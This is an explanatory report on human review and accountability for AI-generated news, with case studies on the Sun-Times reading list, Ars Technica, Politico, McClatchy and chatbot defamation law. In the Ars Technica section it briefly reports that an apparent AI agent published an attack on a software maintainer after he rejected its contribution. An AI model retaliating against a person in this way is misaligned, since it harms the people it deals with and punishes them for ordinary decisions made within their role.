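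A byline doesn't prove human review either. In September 2026 Cleveland.com, the website of *The Plain Dealer*, published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, she said she had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site said it had added her byline in error and changed it to "Cleveland.com Express Desk". That desk uses AI tools and promises staff review in its published description. Durbin could expose the mistake because she was a real person who knew what she had written, but readers could not have spotted it.

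Sometimes a failure of human review is visible in the published text. In May 2026 a *Telegraph* story about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping contained what looked like a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings. In July *Bristol Live* left a chatbot's remarks at the end of a Facebook post, where readers noticed them. Tobitt has collected many such cases. They show that nobody read those passages properly before publication, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because an unchecked article without leftover chatbot text looks like any other.

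Journalists may not follow a rule that requires review. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* bans AI from writing articles and requires a journalist to process whatever its AI tools return. In May 2026, it had to remove seven paragraphs of an article that contained fabricated quotes and sources, and its editor-in-chief said the journalist had clearly not followed either rule.

### The dispute over Brown Brothers Media

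Brown Brothers Media, a Singapore-based company, shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify a promise of human review. It buys established sites such as *Space Daily*, *VegOut* and *Silicon Canals* and fills them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across the network, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation by Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) for the technology site Futurism. The company said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month.

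Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines* (2026), last updated in May, state that human editors "review, fact-check, and approve all content" before publication. The company accepts editorial responsibility for accuracy and says that its team page lists the editors who do this work. As written, this policy comes close to what the European Commission asks of a publisher that wants to omit the label.

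Brown Brothers Media's record gives readers reason to doubt it. Futurism found more than 50 invented writers on the company's sites, according to Ziua News' *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), a Romanian translation of the investigation. One of them, "Dr. James Whitfield", was supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency, which had no record of him. Yet the company had described its writers as "real people with real expertise" in an undated announcement, *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*.

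Justin Brown, one of the founders, admitted to Futurism that before May 2026 the sites had used bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials. He called this wrong and said the company had stopped. In April, *Space Daily* published an article that began with a chatbot's statement that it had its sources and would now write the piece. An editor who read even the first sentence would have removed it. Both happened before the company says it changed its practices, so they damage its credibility but do not disprove its claim about the later articles.

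The staffing figures suggest that review time is limited, but they don't prove it. Futurism put the staff at about a dozen, including the three founders, while Brown Brothers Media claims more than 30 writers, editors, designers and developers. As an illustration, if the network published 5,000 articles a month and each person worked 160 hours, 12 people doing nothing but review would have 23 minutes per article. Four editors would have less than eight minutes, which might be enough to read an article but rarely to fact-check one properly. The company could show how much review takes place by releasing its records.

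The strongest evidence about the period after May comes from the articles themselves. Futurism reported that the sites still appeared to publish fully AI-generated text, now under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team", and that some of these articles were personal essays. An editor may still have checked these texts, but fact-checking a personal essay would mean asking whose experience it described, and an editorial team can't have had one person's experiences. Futurism also found contradictions between articles under bylines that did seem to belong to real people, who were publishing an implausible number of stories a week.

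*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, by 30 September. Most of its traffic had apparently come from Google, which had offered only a generic comment during the investigation. After the story appeared, the sites showed signs of heavy suppression in Google's search and news results, according to Mancini in *Google Warns Publishers That Fake Writers*. It is not publicly known whether the suppression led the company to stop publishing.

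Google has since told publishers that fabricated author profiles are deceptive and a sign of a low-quality page. That should discourage fake authors like Dr. Whitfield, but it wouldn't stop a site from crediting all its articles to a real editor who never reads them.

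## Who answers for an AI-assisted story

An editor who puts their name on every article without reading any may still have to answer for what the site publishes. How they answer for a false story depends on who is asking. Someone it harmed may want compensation, readers want to know what was wrong, and the publisher wants to know whose mistake it was.

Legal liability means a court can order a party to pay damages or stop repeating a statement. Editorial responsibility rests with whoever answers for the publication, even if someone else made the mistake. Professional blame is the judgment that a particular person did their job badly, and that person may lose the job as a result. The duty to explain the error to readers and correct it often falls on people who did not cause it.

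Suppose a reporter writes, correctly, that prosecutors have charged a shopkeeper with fraud. The paper's AI tool summarizes this as a conviction, and an editor with 80 summaries to approve that day lets it through. The shopkeeper would probably sue the publishing company. The editor-in-chief has editorial responsibility. Colleagues might blame the editor who approved the summary, or the manager who decided that one person could check 80. The reporter did nothing wrong but may have to take the shopkeeper's phone call, because the reporter's name is on the original story.

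### The responsibility gap

In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody deserves blame. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for misusing it and the manufacturer for its defects. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so Matthias thought neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict or control it well enough to be responsible.

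He was writing about machines in general, long before newsrooms had language models. Applied to a false claim in an AI-written article, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a model invents a damaging claim, nobody has both. The developers don't know that the article exists, and the editor can stop the article but doesn't know that the claim is false.
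3. So nobody is to blame for the claim.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the knowledge requirement is too strict. People can be to blame for not knowing something they should have found out. An editor who publishes an invented quotation without looking for it in the source doesn't know it is invented, but is responsible for not knowing. The first premise would be better if it required only that the person knew of the danger or could reasonably have discovered it.

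With that change, the second premise is false in most newsroom cases. Nobody can predict which quotation a model will invent, but anyone who uses one professionally should know that it sometimes invents them. Editors also have a form of control that the operator of an autonomous robot may lack, because a draft can't damage anyone's reputation until somebody publishes it. Whoever chose to publish it therefore accepted the risk, and can't excuse an error by saying that the model wrote it.

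This reply is convincing, but it doesn't always mean that the person who approved the text is to blame. In the shopkeeper's case, the manager accepted most of the risk by assigning 80 summaries to one editor. Sometimes no single person sees the whole risk, as when developers don't tell editors about a tool's known weakness. Even then, whoever was supposed to tell the editors could reasonably be blamed.

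Accepting a risk also doesn't always make someone blameworthy. If a newsroom checks every claim in a draft against good documents and still publishes an error that no reasonable check would have found, it has been unlucky, as it would be if a trusted source lied. Journalists who have few ways to find out what an AI search missed, like those Yu and colleagues interviewed, have a better excuse than someone who never opened the source.

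The argument is strongest for a chatbot that answers readers directly, because no one decides to publish any particular sentence. Someone did choose to let it publish sentences that no one had read, but it is debatable whether that general decision is connected closely enough to a particular false accusation to justify serious blame for it.

So there are probably some harms for which nobody deserves blame, but far fewer than Matthias's argument suggests. Even in those cases, the publisher has to correct the story, and a court may hold the publisher liable.

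### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued that the person operating an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

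One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded badly. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish also drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

A journalist is in a moral crumple zone only if they are blamed for something they had little control over, while people with more control escape blame. Being blamed isn't enough, since they may deserve it. The editor with 80 summaries would be in a crumple zone if the newspaper disciplined that editor and kept the workload. A reporter might be in one too if managers had put the reporter's byline on an AI rewrite.

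### The *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of books credited to real authors. More than half the books did not exist, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. One of the nonexistent books was *Tidewater*, which the list attributed to Isabel Allende.

The list was part of "Heat Index", a 64-page guide. According to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, a freelance writer produced the guide for a content distributor, which sold it to the newspaper. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had generated the list with AI and not checked it. The distributor was King Features, a unit of the media company Hearst. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the guide.

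The *Sun-Times* first responded on social media that the list was not editorial content, meaning its own journalists had not made it. That was true, but readers had found the list in their newspaper, and the paper had chosen to print it. A few hours later Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, acknowledged that the editorial team had not reviewed the list before publication, as Fox News reported. She published a longer apology on 29 May. In a passage Telander quotes in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, she wrote that after becoming chief executive in September 2024 she "didn't deeply investigate" these special editions and quickly approved continuing them.

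Buscaglia also accepted blame. "No excuses," he told 404 Media (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). King Features ended its relationship with him because he had not disclosed his use of AI, according to eWeek. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear who at King Features was supposed to edit his material, and the *Inquirer*'s publisher said her newsroom had no part in producing such features. No one at King Features or the two newspapers is publicly known to have been penalized.

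Buscaglia was the person closest to the failure, and he is the only one known to have lost work over it. But he was not in a moral crumple zone, because he had plenty of control. Nobody made him use AI for the list, and he could have looked up each title in a few seconds. The blame he received was fair, but the reason King Features gave for dropping him leaves out half of the problem, which is that no one at the newspapers was checking the list. If he had made up the books himself, without AI, the list would have reached print just as easily.

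The scandal came soon after the paper cut its editorial staff by 20%, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Even a larger newsroom might not have read the supplements, because Bell had months earlier approved an existing practice of printing them. The paper replaced the guide in its digital edition with a letter from Bell, and said that it would label licensed material clearly and hold it to the paper's own journalistic standards.

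### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software. He had rejected a contribution from an apparent AI agent, which then seemed to publish an attack on him. The article attributed quotations to his blog that did not appear there. Shambaugh pointed this out, and the site withdrew the article later that day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

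The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called it a "serious failure of our standards" and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, then took "full responsibility" on social media. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to extract verbatim quotations from the blog with an experimental AI tool. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He said that people had written the article itself and that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no role in the error.

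Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Ars Technica announced that it had completed its review and taken "appropriate internal steps". It promised readers a guide to how it uses AI but declined to comment on personnel decisions.

Like Buscaglia, Edwards could have prevented the error. The blog was public, and searching it for each quotation would have taken a minute or two. He also knew more than most reporters about how AI tools fail. He was ill, but he said he should have taken a sick day. Elish's idea only partly fits his case because, although the punishment fell on the person nearest the failure, he had real control.

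It is harder to tell whether anyone else was partly to blame. Neither Fisher's published remarks nor the later announcement explained whether an editor had compared the quotations with the blog, or whether the site normally expected anyone to. If the site did not expect this check, a rule against unlabelled AI text depended entirely on each reporter's care. One person taking full responsibility may be honest and generous to colleagues, but it also makes it easier for an organisation to stop asking questions. Ars Technica corrected its error quickly and apologised to the person it had misquoted, but it explained much less about how the quotations got past its editing.

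### Does endorsing a text make it one's own?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* responded in opposite ways to outside contributors who had used AI. The FT published a column on American tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, and readers complained that it sounded machine-written. Three days later the paper put a note above the column. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article* reproduces the note. According to it, AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and the paper's code prohibits using AI in the writing process.

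The *Journal*'s contributor was the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who had criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's handling of the bond market. Druckenmiller said that "of course" he had used AI to help draft the piece, and compared it to using a calculator, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him, saying the question was whether the piece expressed the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing and credibility to make it.

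It is odd that Hausmann was the one reprimanded, since he had AI shorten an existing draft, while Druckenmiller said he now writes everything with AI. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI distorts opinions less when it reworks a person's own prose, so if Hausmann wrote the longer draft himself, his column may well have been closer than Druckenmiller's to what its author would have written unaided. However, the FT was enforcing a rule about how people write, whereas Gigot was asking whether the author meant what he published.

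Gigot's best argument is the comparison between AI and human ghostwriters. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) points out that junior staff and public relations firms have long written opinion pieces for famous people. A politician who delivers a speech someone else wrote still has to defend it. Druckenmiller can likewise be asked to justify every claim in his article, and he can't blame the software if he is wrong.

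The American Conservative's *AI Writing Policy* takes the opposite view, that journalists can be responsible for a whole article only if they write all of it. This can't be right as a general rule, since editors-in-chief answer for articles they did not write. The magazine's better argument is that reporters who look up a minor fact for a background paragraph sometimes discover something that changes the entire story, and they lose that chance if a model supplies the paragraph. This is a good reason for reporters to write their own copy, but it concerns the quality of their work rather than who answers for it.

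A person can make an AI-written opinion their own by sincerely endorsing it, but endorsement cannot make a factual claim true. If Druckenmiller sincerely believes what the article argues, the opinion is his, whoever chose the words. Edwards became answerable for the quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog when he put his name to them, but they were still not Shambaugh's words. A news editor who approves a draft vouches for facts about other people, so agreeing with the draft is no substitute for checking it.

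People can approve AI drafts that exaggerate even their own opinions, as happened in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Comparing AI drafting to using a calculator makes it sound more neutral than it is, because a calculator doesn't choose what to emphasise. An author's endorsement means more if they had already formed a view, read the draft closely and could defend it without the tool. Druckenmiller, who has decades of experience with financial markets, probably meets these conditions, but an editor with ten minutes to approve a story about hospital waiting times may not.

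Gigot does not accept endorsement from everyone. In a column excerpted in Roush's *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2026), he explained that his staff may not let AI draft columns or editorials, partly because young writers need to learn to write. He argued that outside contributors are different because they are not professional writers and readers want their expertise. Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, objects that Druckenmiller's view was unoriginal and interesting only because of who he is. That is a fair complaint about which opinions get published, but if readers mainly want to know what Druckenmiller thinks, his endorsement gives them most of what they want.

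An author can take responsibility for every word of an AI-assisted story and still owe it to readers to say that AI was used. According to Jewish World Review, the investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" to publish such a story without disclosing this in the first sentence.

Other papers have been stricter than the FT, which left Hausmann's column online. *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* removed an apparently AI-generated guest article by the premier of the German state of Thuringia, and *Tagesspiegel* took down an article by one of its own writers while it investigated, DW reported. *The Sydney Morning Herald* removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it, according to Tobitt.

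### Who can be sued

Under American law, a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory statement whether the words came from a reporter, a letter writer or a machine, because the newspaper published them. The person suing normally also has to prove fault. A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

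A newspaper that published an AI-written accusation without checking it would have trouble denying negligence, since these systems are so well known to invent things. Many American courts excuse a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's story with no reason to doubt it. That defence would probably not protect a newspaper that relied on a chatbot whose maker warns users to check its answers.

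Actual malice is harder to apply because it depends on what someone at the newspaper was thinking. If an editor publishes an accusation against a senator despite doubting it, the senator has a case, but if nobody read the accusation, there may be no editor who doubted it. The Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate is not enough alone to prove actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A court might decide that publishing unread AI text is itself reckless. Otherwise, a publisher could be safer from public figures' lawsuits when nobody reviewed its text than when someone reviewed it and had doubts. This would be a legal version of Matthias's gap and would give publishers a perverse incentive to skip review.

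Courts have so far said more about AI companies. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an accused embezzler. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings. It also held that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice, and that he had admitted he suffered no damage.

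The court rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a product it knew would make mistakes. But the case was unusually weak, because Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the claim was false and never published it. If a journalist did publish such a claim, according to AEI (2025), the person it defamed would have a much better chance against the newspaper than against the AI company, which AEI regards as sound policy. The company's warnings help protect it, but they also make it harder for a newspaper to say that it had no reason to check.

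On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I took a tougher line with an AI company, holding Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), one overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so the legal protections for search engines and hosts of other people's material do not apply (LG München I, 2026). According to PPC Land's summary, the court reasoned that the overviews are worded differently from their sources and contain claims found in none of them, and that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy.

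The court issued an injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under German law, such an injunction does not require proof that anyone was at fault, so there is little need to decide whom to blame. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International. If the reasoning is upheld, it could also matter to publishers that put chatbots on their own sites, because those chatbots also write answers in new words.

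American law is also less settled than *Walters* suggests. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI tools falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes. Unlike Walters, he says he warned the company repeatedly from December 2023, and that the tools produced the 22 statements at issue after he wrote again in the summer of 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the court had to accept his allegations as true at this stage and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 users reached by false statements came from the chatbot itself, and Google disputes its reliability.

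English courts have yet to decide who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement, according to Tedone (2026). Claimants in England and Wales must also show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one sceptical user saw the statement. If a newspaper repeats the statement to thousands of readers, serious harm is much easier to prove, and the newspaper is clearly the publisher of what it printed.

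### What the professional codes require

Press councils mostly apply old principles to AI. The German Press Council's code makes publishers that sign up to it responsible for all their editorial content, explicitly including artificially generated material. The council's most severe sanction is a public reprimand. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations issued in 2023, also holds media outlets accountable for everything they publish, and says they should decide in advance who is responsible for each use of AI. The 2014 code of the Society of Professional Journalists in the US does not mention AI, but it asks journalists to correct their mistakes promptly and explain the corrections clearly.

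Newsroom policies tend to hold individuals responsible. At OPB, the public broadcaster in Oregon, journalists and editors must verify all AI-assisted material, and journalists "remain fully responsible" for its accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* makes writers, editors, designers and producers directly responsible for what they create and publish. One newsroom leader told the Columbia Journalism Review that every journalist in their newsroom is responsible for every word they publish.

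Such rules make clear that nobody can blame the software. They are fair to a reporter who chose to use a chatbot and had time to check its answer. They are less fair to an editor with 80 summaries to approve, who is assigned the blame for any error in advance, even without enough time to check. The Paris Charter is more useful here, because a publisher that has to name the people responsible in advance would also have to name whoever set the editor's workload. The EU's condition of editorial responsibility requires less, because it lets a publisher name the company instead of a person.

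## Power between managers and journalists

A newsroom can hold an editor responsible for every AI summary they approve, but a manager usually decides whether the editor has eight to approve or 80. This is an example of a power asymmetry, in which one party sets the terms of another's work and can shift burdens or blame to them. Managers and journalists have always had such a relationship, and one argument against relying on human review is that it makes the asymmetry worse.

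The person who reviews AI text usually doesn't choose the tool or decide how much it produces. But if an error gets through, the reviewer has approved the text or has their byline on it. Managers can therefore raise output and gain the extra traffic while the reviewer risks their professional reputation on each item. If the publisher did not promise human review, its managers would have to defend the tool itself.

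In this invented example, an editor spends an eight-hour day reviewing 40 generated versions, at 12 minutes each. One version in 20 contains an error and the editor catches 80% of the errors, so 0.4 a day reach readers. A manager then doubles the volume, which leaves six minutes for each version, and the catch rate falls to 60%. Now 1.6 errors a day reach readers, four times as many as before, and the editor approved every one of them. The manager has little reason to stop at 80 versions a day unless some of the blame for the errors goes to whoever set that number.

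Most of the public evidence on whether newsrooms work like this comes from disputes at two American news organisations, Politico and McClatchy.

### Politico's two AI tools

Journalists at Politico and its sister title E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, a branch of the NewsGuild, the largest union of American journalists. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Another clause, which Techdirt quotes, requires any use of AI in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

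During the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Politico ran AI-generated "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage without editing them first. According to Roush (2025) in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*, the union complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union also said that the company later removed such errors quietly, without following its usual correction procedure.

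The other tool, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with CapitolAI so that paying subscribers could generate policy reports under Politico's brand. No editor saw the reports, which ran to about 500 words and cited articles by Politico's journalists. According to the union, the tool's output described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law and attributed lobbying causes to groups that did not exist.

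The union took both tools to arbitration, where an independent arbitrator, rather than a court, settles disputes under the contract. Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified for management. When asked about some of Report Builder's faulty output, he said he would not publish it as articles because it did not reflect reality, according to an account excerpted by Talking Biz News. But he argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output, so newsroom standards did not apply.

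Schatz's argument is circular because it uses the lack of editorial review as a reason not to apply the rules that require review. News companies sell some things that their journalists don't edit, such as databases, and a subscriber who presses a button to generate a report may expect something rougher than an article. But these reports carried Politico's name and cited its reporters, so a subscriber had good reason to expect Politico's standards.

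On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases. He found that management had not given proper notice, bargained or provided human oversight. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him as calling some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd". He compared AI "as used in these instances" unfavourably with human work, but did not rule that AI has no place in journalism.

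Most public information about the ruling comes from the union that won. Management's response, which Ponsford (2025) reproduces in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, doesn't contest the findings. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and added that the media were changing fast and Politico had to adapt. In 2026, after months of talks, the company agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

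This case complicates the argument that human review strengthens managers, because at Politico managers had skipped the review and journalists were demanding it. The requirement limited management because it was in a contract, alongside duties to give notice and to bargain, and an outsider could enforce it. But enforcement was slow. The ruling came 15 months after the union filed its first grievance (a formal complaint that an employer has broken the contract) in August 2024, and by then Report Builder had been available for eight months.

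Schatz's testimony also illustrates a knowledge silo, in which one department has information that another needs. Politico's engineers knew how Report Builder worked, while its journalists knew that *Roe* was no longer law and would have spotted that error at once. No procedure combined their knowledge before a subscriber read the report.

Such divisions are common. Journalists in one of the Dutch newsrooms that Dodds and colleagues studied also depended on a separate IT department, and most newsrooms in Lambertini and colleagues' survey had no AI representation among their journalists. These divisions can favour managers even if nobody planned them. Reviewers who never meet the people who build a tool can only learn about its known weaknesses, or ask for a different prompt, through the managers who oversee both departments.

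### More inventory at McClatchy

McClatchy's content scaling agent runs on Anthropic's Claude model. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* describes how it works. The user gives it links to one or more McClatchy articles, then chooses up to five target audiences and a length of 200 to 1,500 words. It can produce bullet points, a video script or an explainer worded to do well on Google. In April 2026, for example, the *Miami Herald* published a story of almost 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales on which customers weigh themselves, and eight days later it published a 212-word version. According to the tool's guide, humans must review its output.

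Executives were open about wanting to publish more. Eric Nelson, then vice president of local news, told staff on 17 March, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." He said that journalists who embraced the tool would win and that "defiant" ones would fall behind.

Journalists had little say in the tool's introduction. Those at the *Sacramento Bee* found out about it when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. Staff at the *Tacoma News Tribune* had found out when they noticed an AI rewrite of a colleague's story on the paper's website, adapted for readers who didn't live nearby. Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter and a union leader, called it a test that nobody had told the staff about, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The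 Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). She said that when reporters asked for the reason, senior newsroom staff did little more than confirm that the paper was doing it.

The sharpest conflict was over bylines. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which then had no union, the AI versions at first carried a generic staff byline. In February McClatchy began putting reporters' names on them, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. At the March meeting, Kathy Vetter, the chain's chief of staff for local news, said that if a contract did not allow reporters to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". If it did, she said, an editor could put their own name on the story instead. Nelson said the names would show Google that the stories had authority.

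Vetter also argued that crediting AI would belittle reporters' work on the original. She has a point, because a summary of somebody's reporting should credit that person. But a byline also means that the reporter vouches for the text, which a reporter who hasn't seen the summary can't do. The *Miami Herald*'s label, "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter, credits the reporter without implying that they checked the summary.

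On 27 March, 31 of the 35 union members at the *Sacramento Bee* told management that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's output, as their contract allowed, according to TheWrap. The paper complied. Unions in Miami, Sacramento, Kansas City, Idaho and Washington state filed grievances. Many of their contracts require advance notice of new technology, usually 30 days. It is unclear how the grievances ended.

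Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the *Idaho Statesman* and a union officer, told Columbia Journalism Review (*Fighting the Machine*, 2026) that reporters feared they would fall behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track, if they refused bylines on the AI versions.

Management argued that the company could not afford to carry on as before. In a recording of a staff meeting on 20 May, obtained for Straight Arrow's *Newspaper chain's executives tell journalists to accept AI or face ruin*, executives said that revenue was $34 million lower than a year earlier. New users the company could identify had dropped from about 15 million a month to fewer than four million. The company had tried subscription prices from 99 cents to $99 a year without measurably improving subscriber retention. The content scaling agent, by contrast, had produced more than 1,000 stories and seven million page views,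 and four of April's five most successful AI versions had drawn more readers than the originals. The company was raising its expectations of reporters and now counted their use of AI in performance reviews.

The 1,000 stories drew seven million views, or about 7,000 each, which is a lot for something an editor can make in minutes. That total is only 3.5% of the roughly 200 million page views McClatchy reported for the previous quarter, although the tool was new in most of its newsrooms. Some of those readers would presumably have opened the original story if there had been no short version, so the real gain was probably smaller than seven million.

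### A new contract, then layoffs

McClatchy told its readers that humans reviewed all its AI work, but it was reluctant to promise its journalists the same. During contract talks for its papers in the Pacific Northwest, the union proposed a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review for any content created by generative AI. In January 2026 the company crossed out the sentence and suggested limiting the requirement to content "substantially" created by AI, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In April McClatchy took down the AI guidelines on the *Miami Herald*'s website.

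On 26 May journalists at the *Idaho Statesman* and four Washington papers went on strike for a day over pay and AI. About a month later they ratified a three-year contract. It bans publishing AI-generated material without human review, and McClatchy may not discipline union members for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026). The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) adds that the contract also bars mandatory production quotas in performance reviews and replacing staff with AI. Besides requiring human review, these terms limit the blame that managers can pass on and the output they can demand. In August the *Centre Daily Times*, where all seven reporters had joined a union drive, ratified an agreement that lets journalists keep their names off AI-assisted stories without penalty.

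On 10 September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised media workers at 17 publications, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*. The *Miami Herald* lost about a quarter of its newsroom. The *Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, Mills Rodrigo reports. The *Statesman*'s contract still requires a person to review AI-generated text, but the published terms don't set a minimum time for each item or limit how many items one person can review, so one editor could technically meet the requirement while reviewing four editors' worth of copy.

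Whether AI caused the layoffs is disputed. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد تشكيل "ماكلاتشي"* (2026) reports that an unnamed source told *The New York Times* that they resulted from poor business performance in parts of the company, not from its use of AI. McClatchy told the Idaho union that the reason for the job cuts was not an inability to pay wages. Both statements could be true, since a company can afford a newsroom and still decide that the newsroom earns too little.

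The *Sacramento Bee*'s contract says that introducing AI may not "directly" lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there and vice chair of its union, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the word "directly" gives management a lot of leeway. A company could cut jobs for financial reasons one month and automate some of the work the next, and the union would have to prove that the two were connected.

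At another staff meeting on 6 November, executives said that the local journalism on which McClatchy had long depended was no longer a viable business, according to Keierleber (2026) in Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*. Under a plan called Project Catalyst, AI systems will take over repetitive tasks from employees throughout the company. Keierleber also reports that McClatchy is launching lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles and sponsored content. It is unclear how much time anyone will have to review those articles.

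### Blame, hierarchy and saved time

The McClatchy case supports the claim that reviewers don't choose the tool or set the volume. But public disputes overstate how common this is, because journalists file grievances about tools that managers imposed on them, not about tools they asked for. The journalists in Dodds and colleagues' Dutch study described having much more say. Vetter reports that even at McClatchy, reporters in Wichita and Raleigh rewrote the tool's drafts so thoroughly that they chose to put their own names on them.

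There is less evidence that reviewers take the blame. In East Idaho News' *Idaho Statesman journalists walk off the job over wages, AI concerns*, *Statesman* reporter Noah Daly said that when the tool makes a mistake, "it's then attributed to the reporter". That would put the reporter in a moral crumple zone if the mistake damaged their career, but no such case at McClatchy is publicly known. The contract's ban on disciplining people for a chatbot's mistakes shows that journalists feared such discipline, but it isn't evidence that anyone had been disciplined. The byline refusals also moved some of the risk to a top editor, whom the *Sacramento Bee* then named on some of the AI versions.

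Publishers can reply that they carry the most serious risk, since they are legally liable for what they publish. Liability gives managers a strong reason to have somebody check a court story, but much less reason to worry about a summary that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum. That mistake defames nobody, but it still embarrasses the reporter named above the summary. The publisher gets the page views the same day, while many such mistakes may reduce readers' trust only gradually.

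Another objection is that newsrooms have always been hierarchical. Editors assigned stories, demanded more stories and rewrote copy under the reporter's name. McClatchy's managers did not need an AI tool to lay off more than 90 people, and those layoffs affected journalists' working lives far more than any review procedure did. Managers' power therefore does not come from human review.

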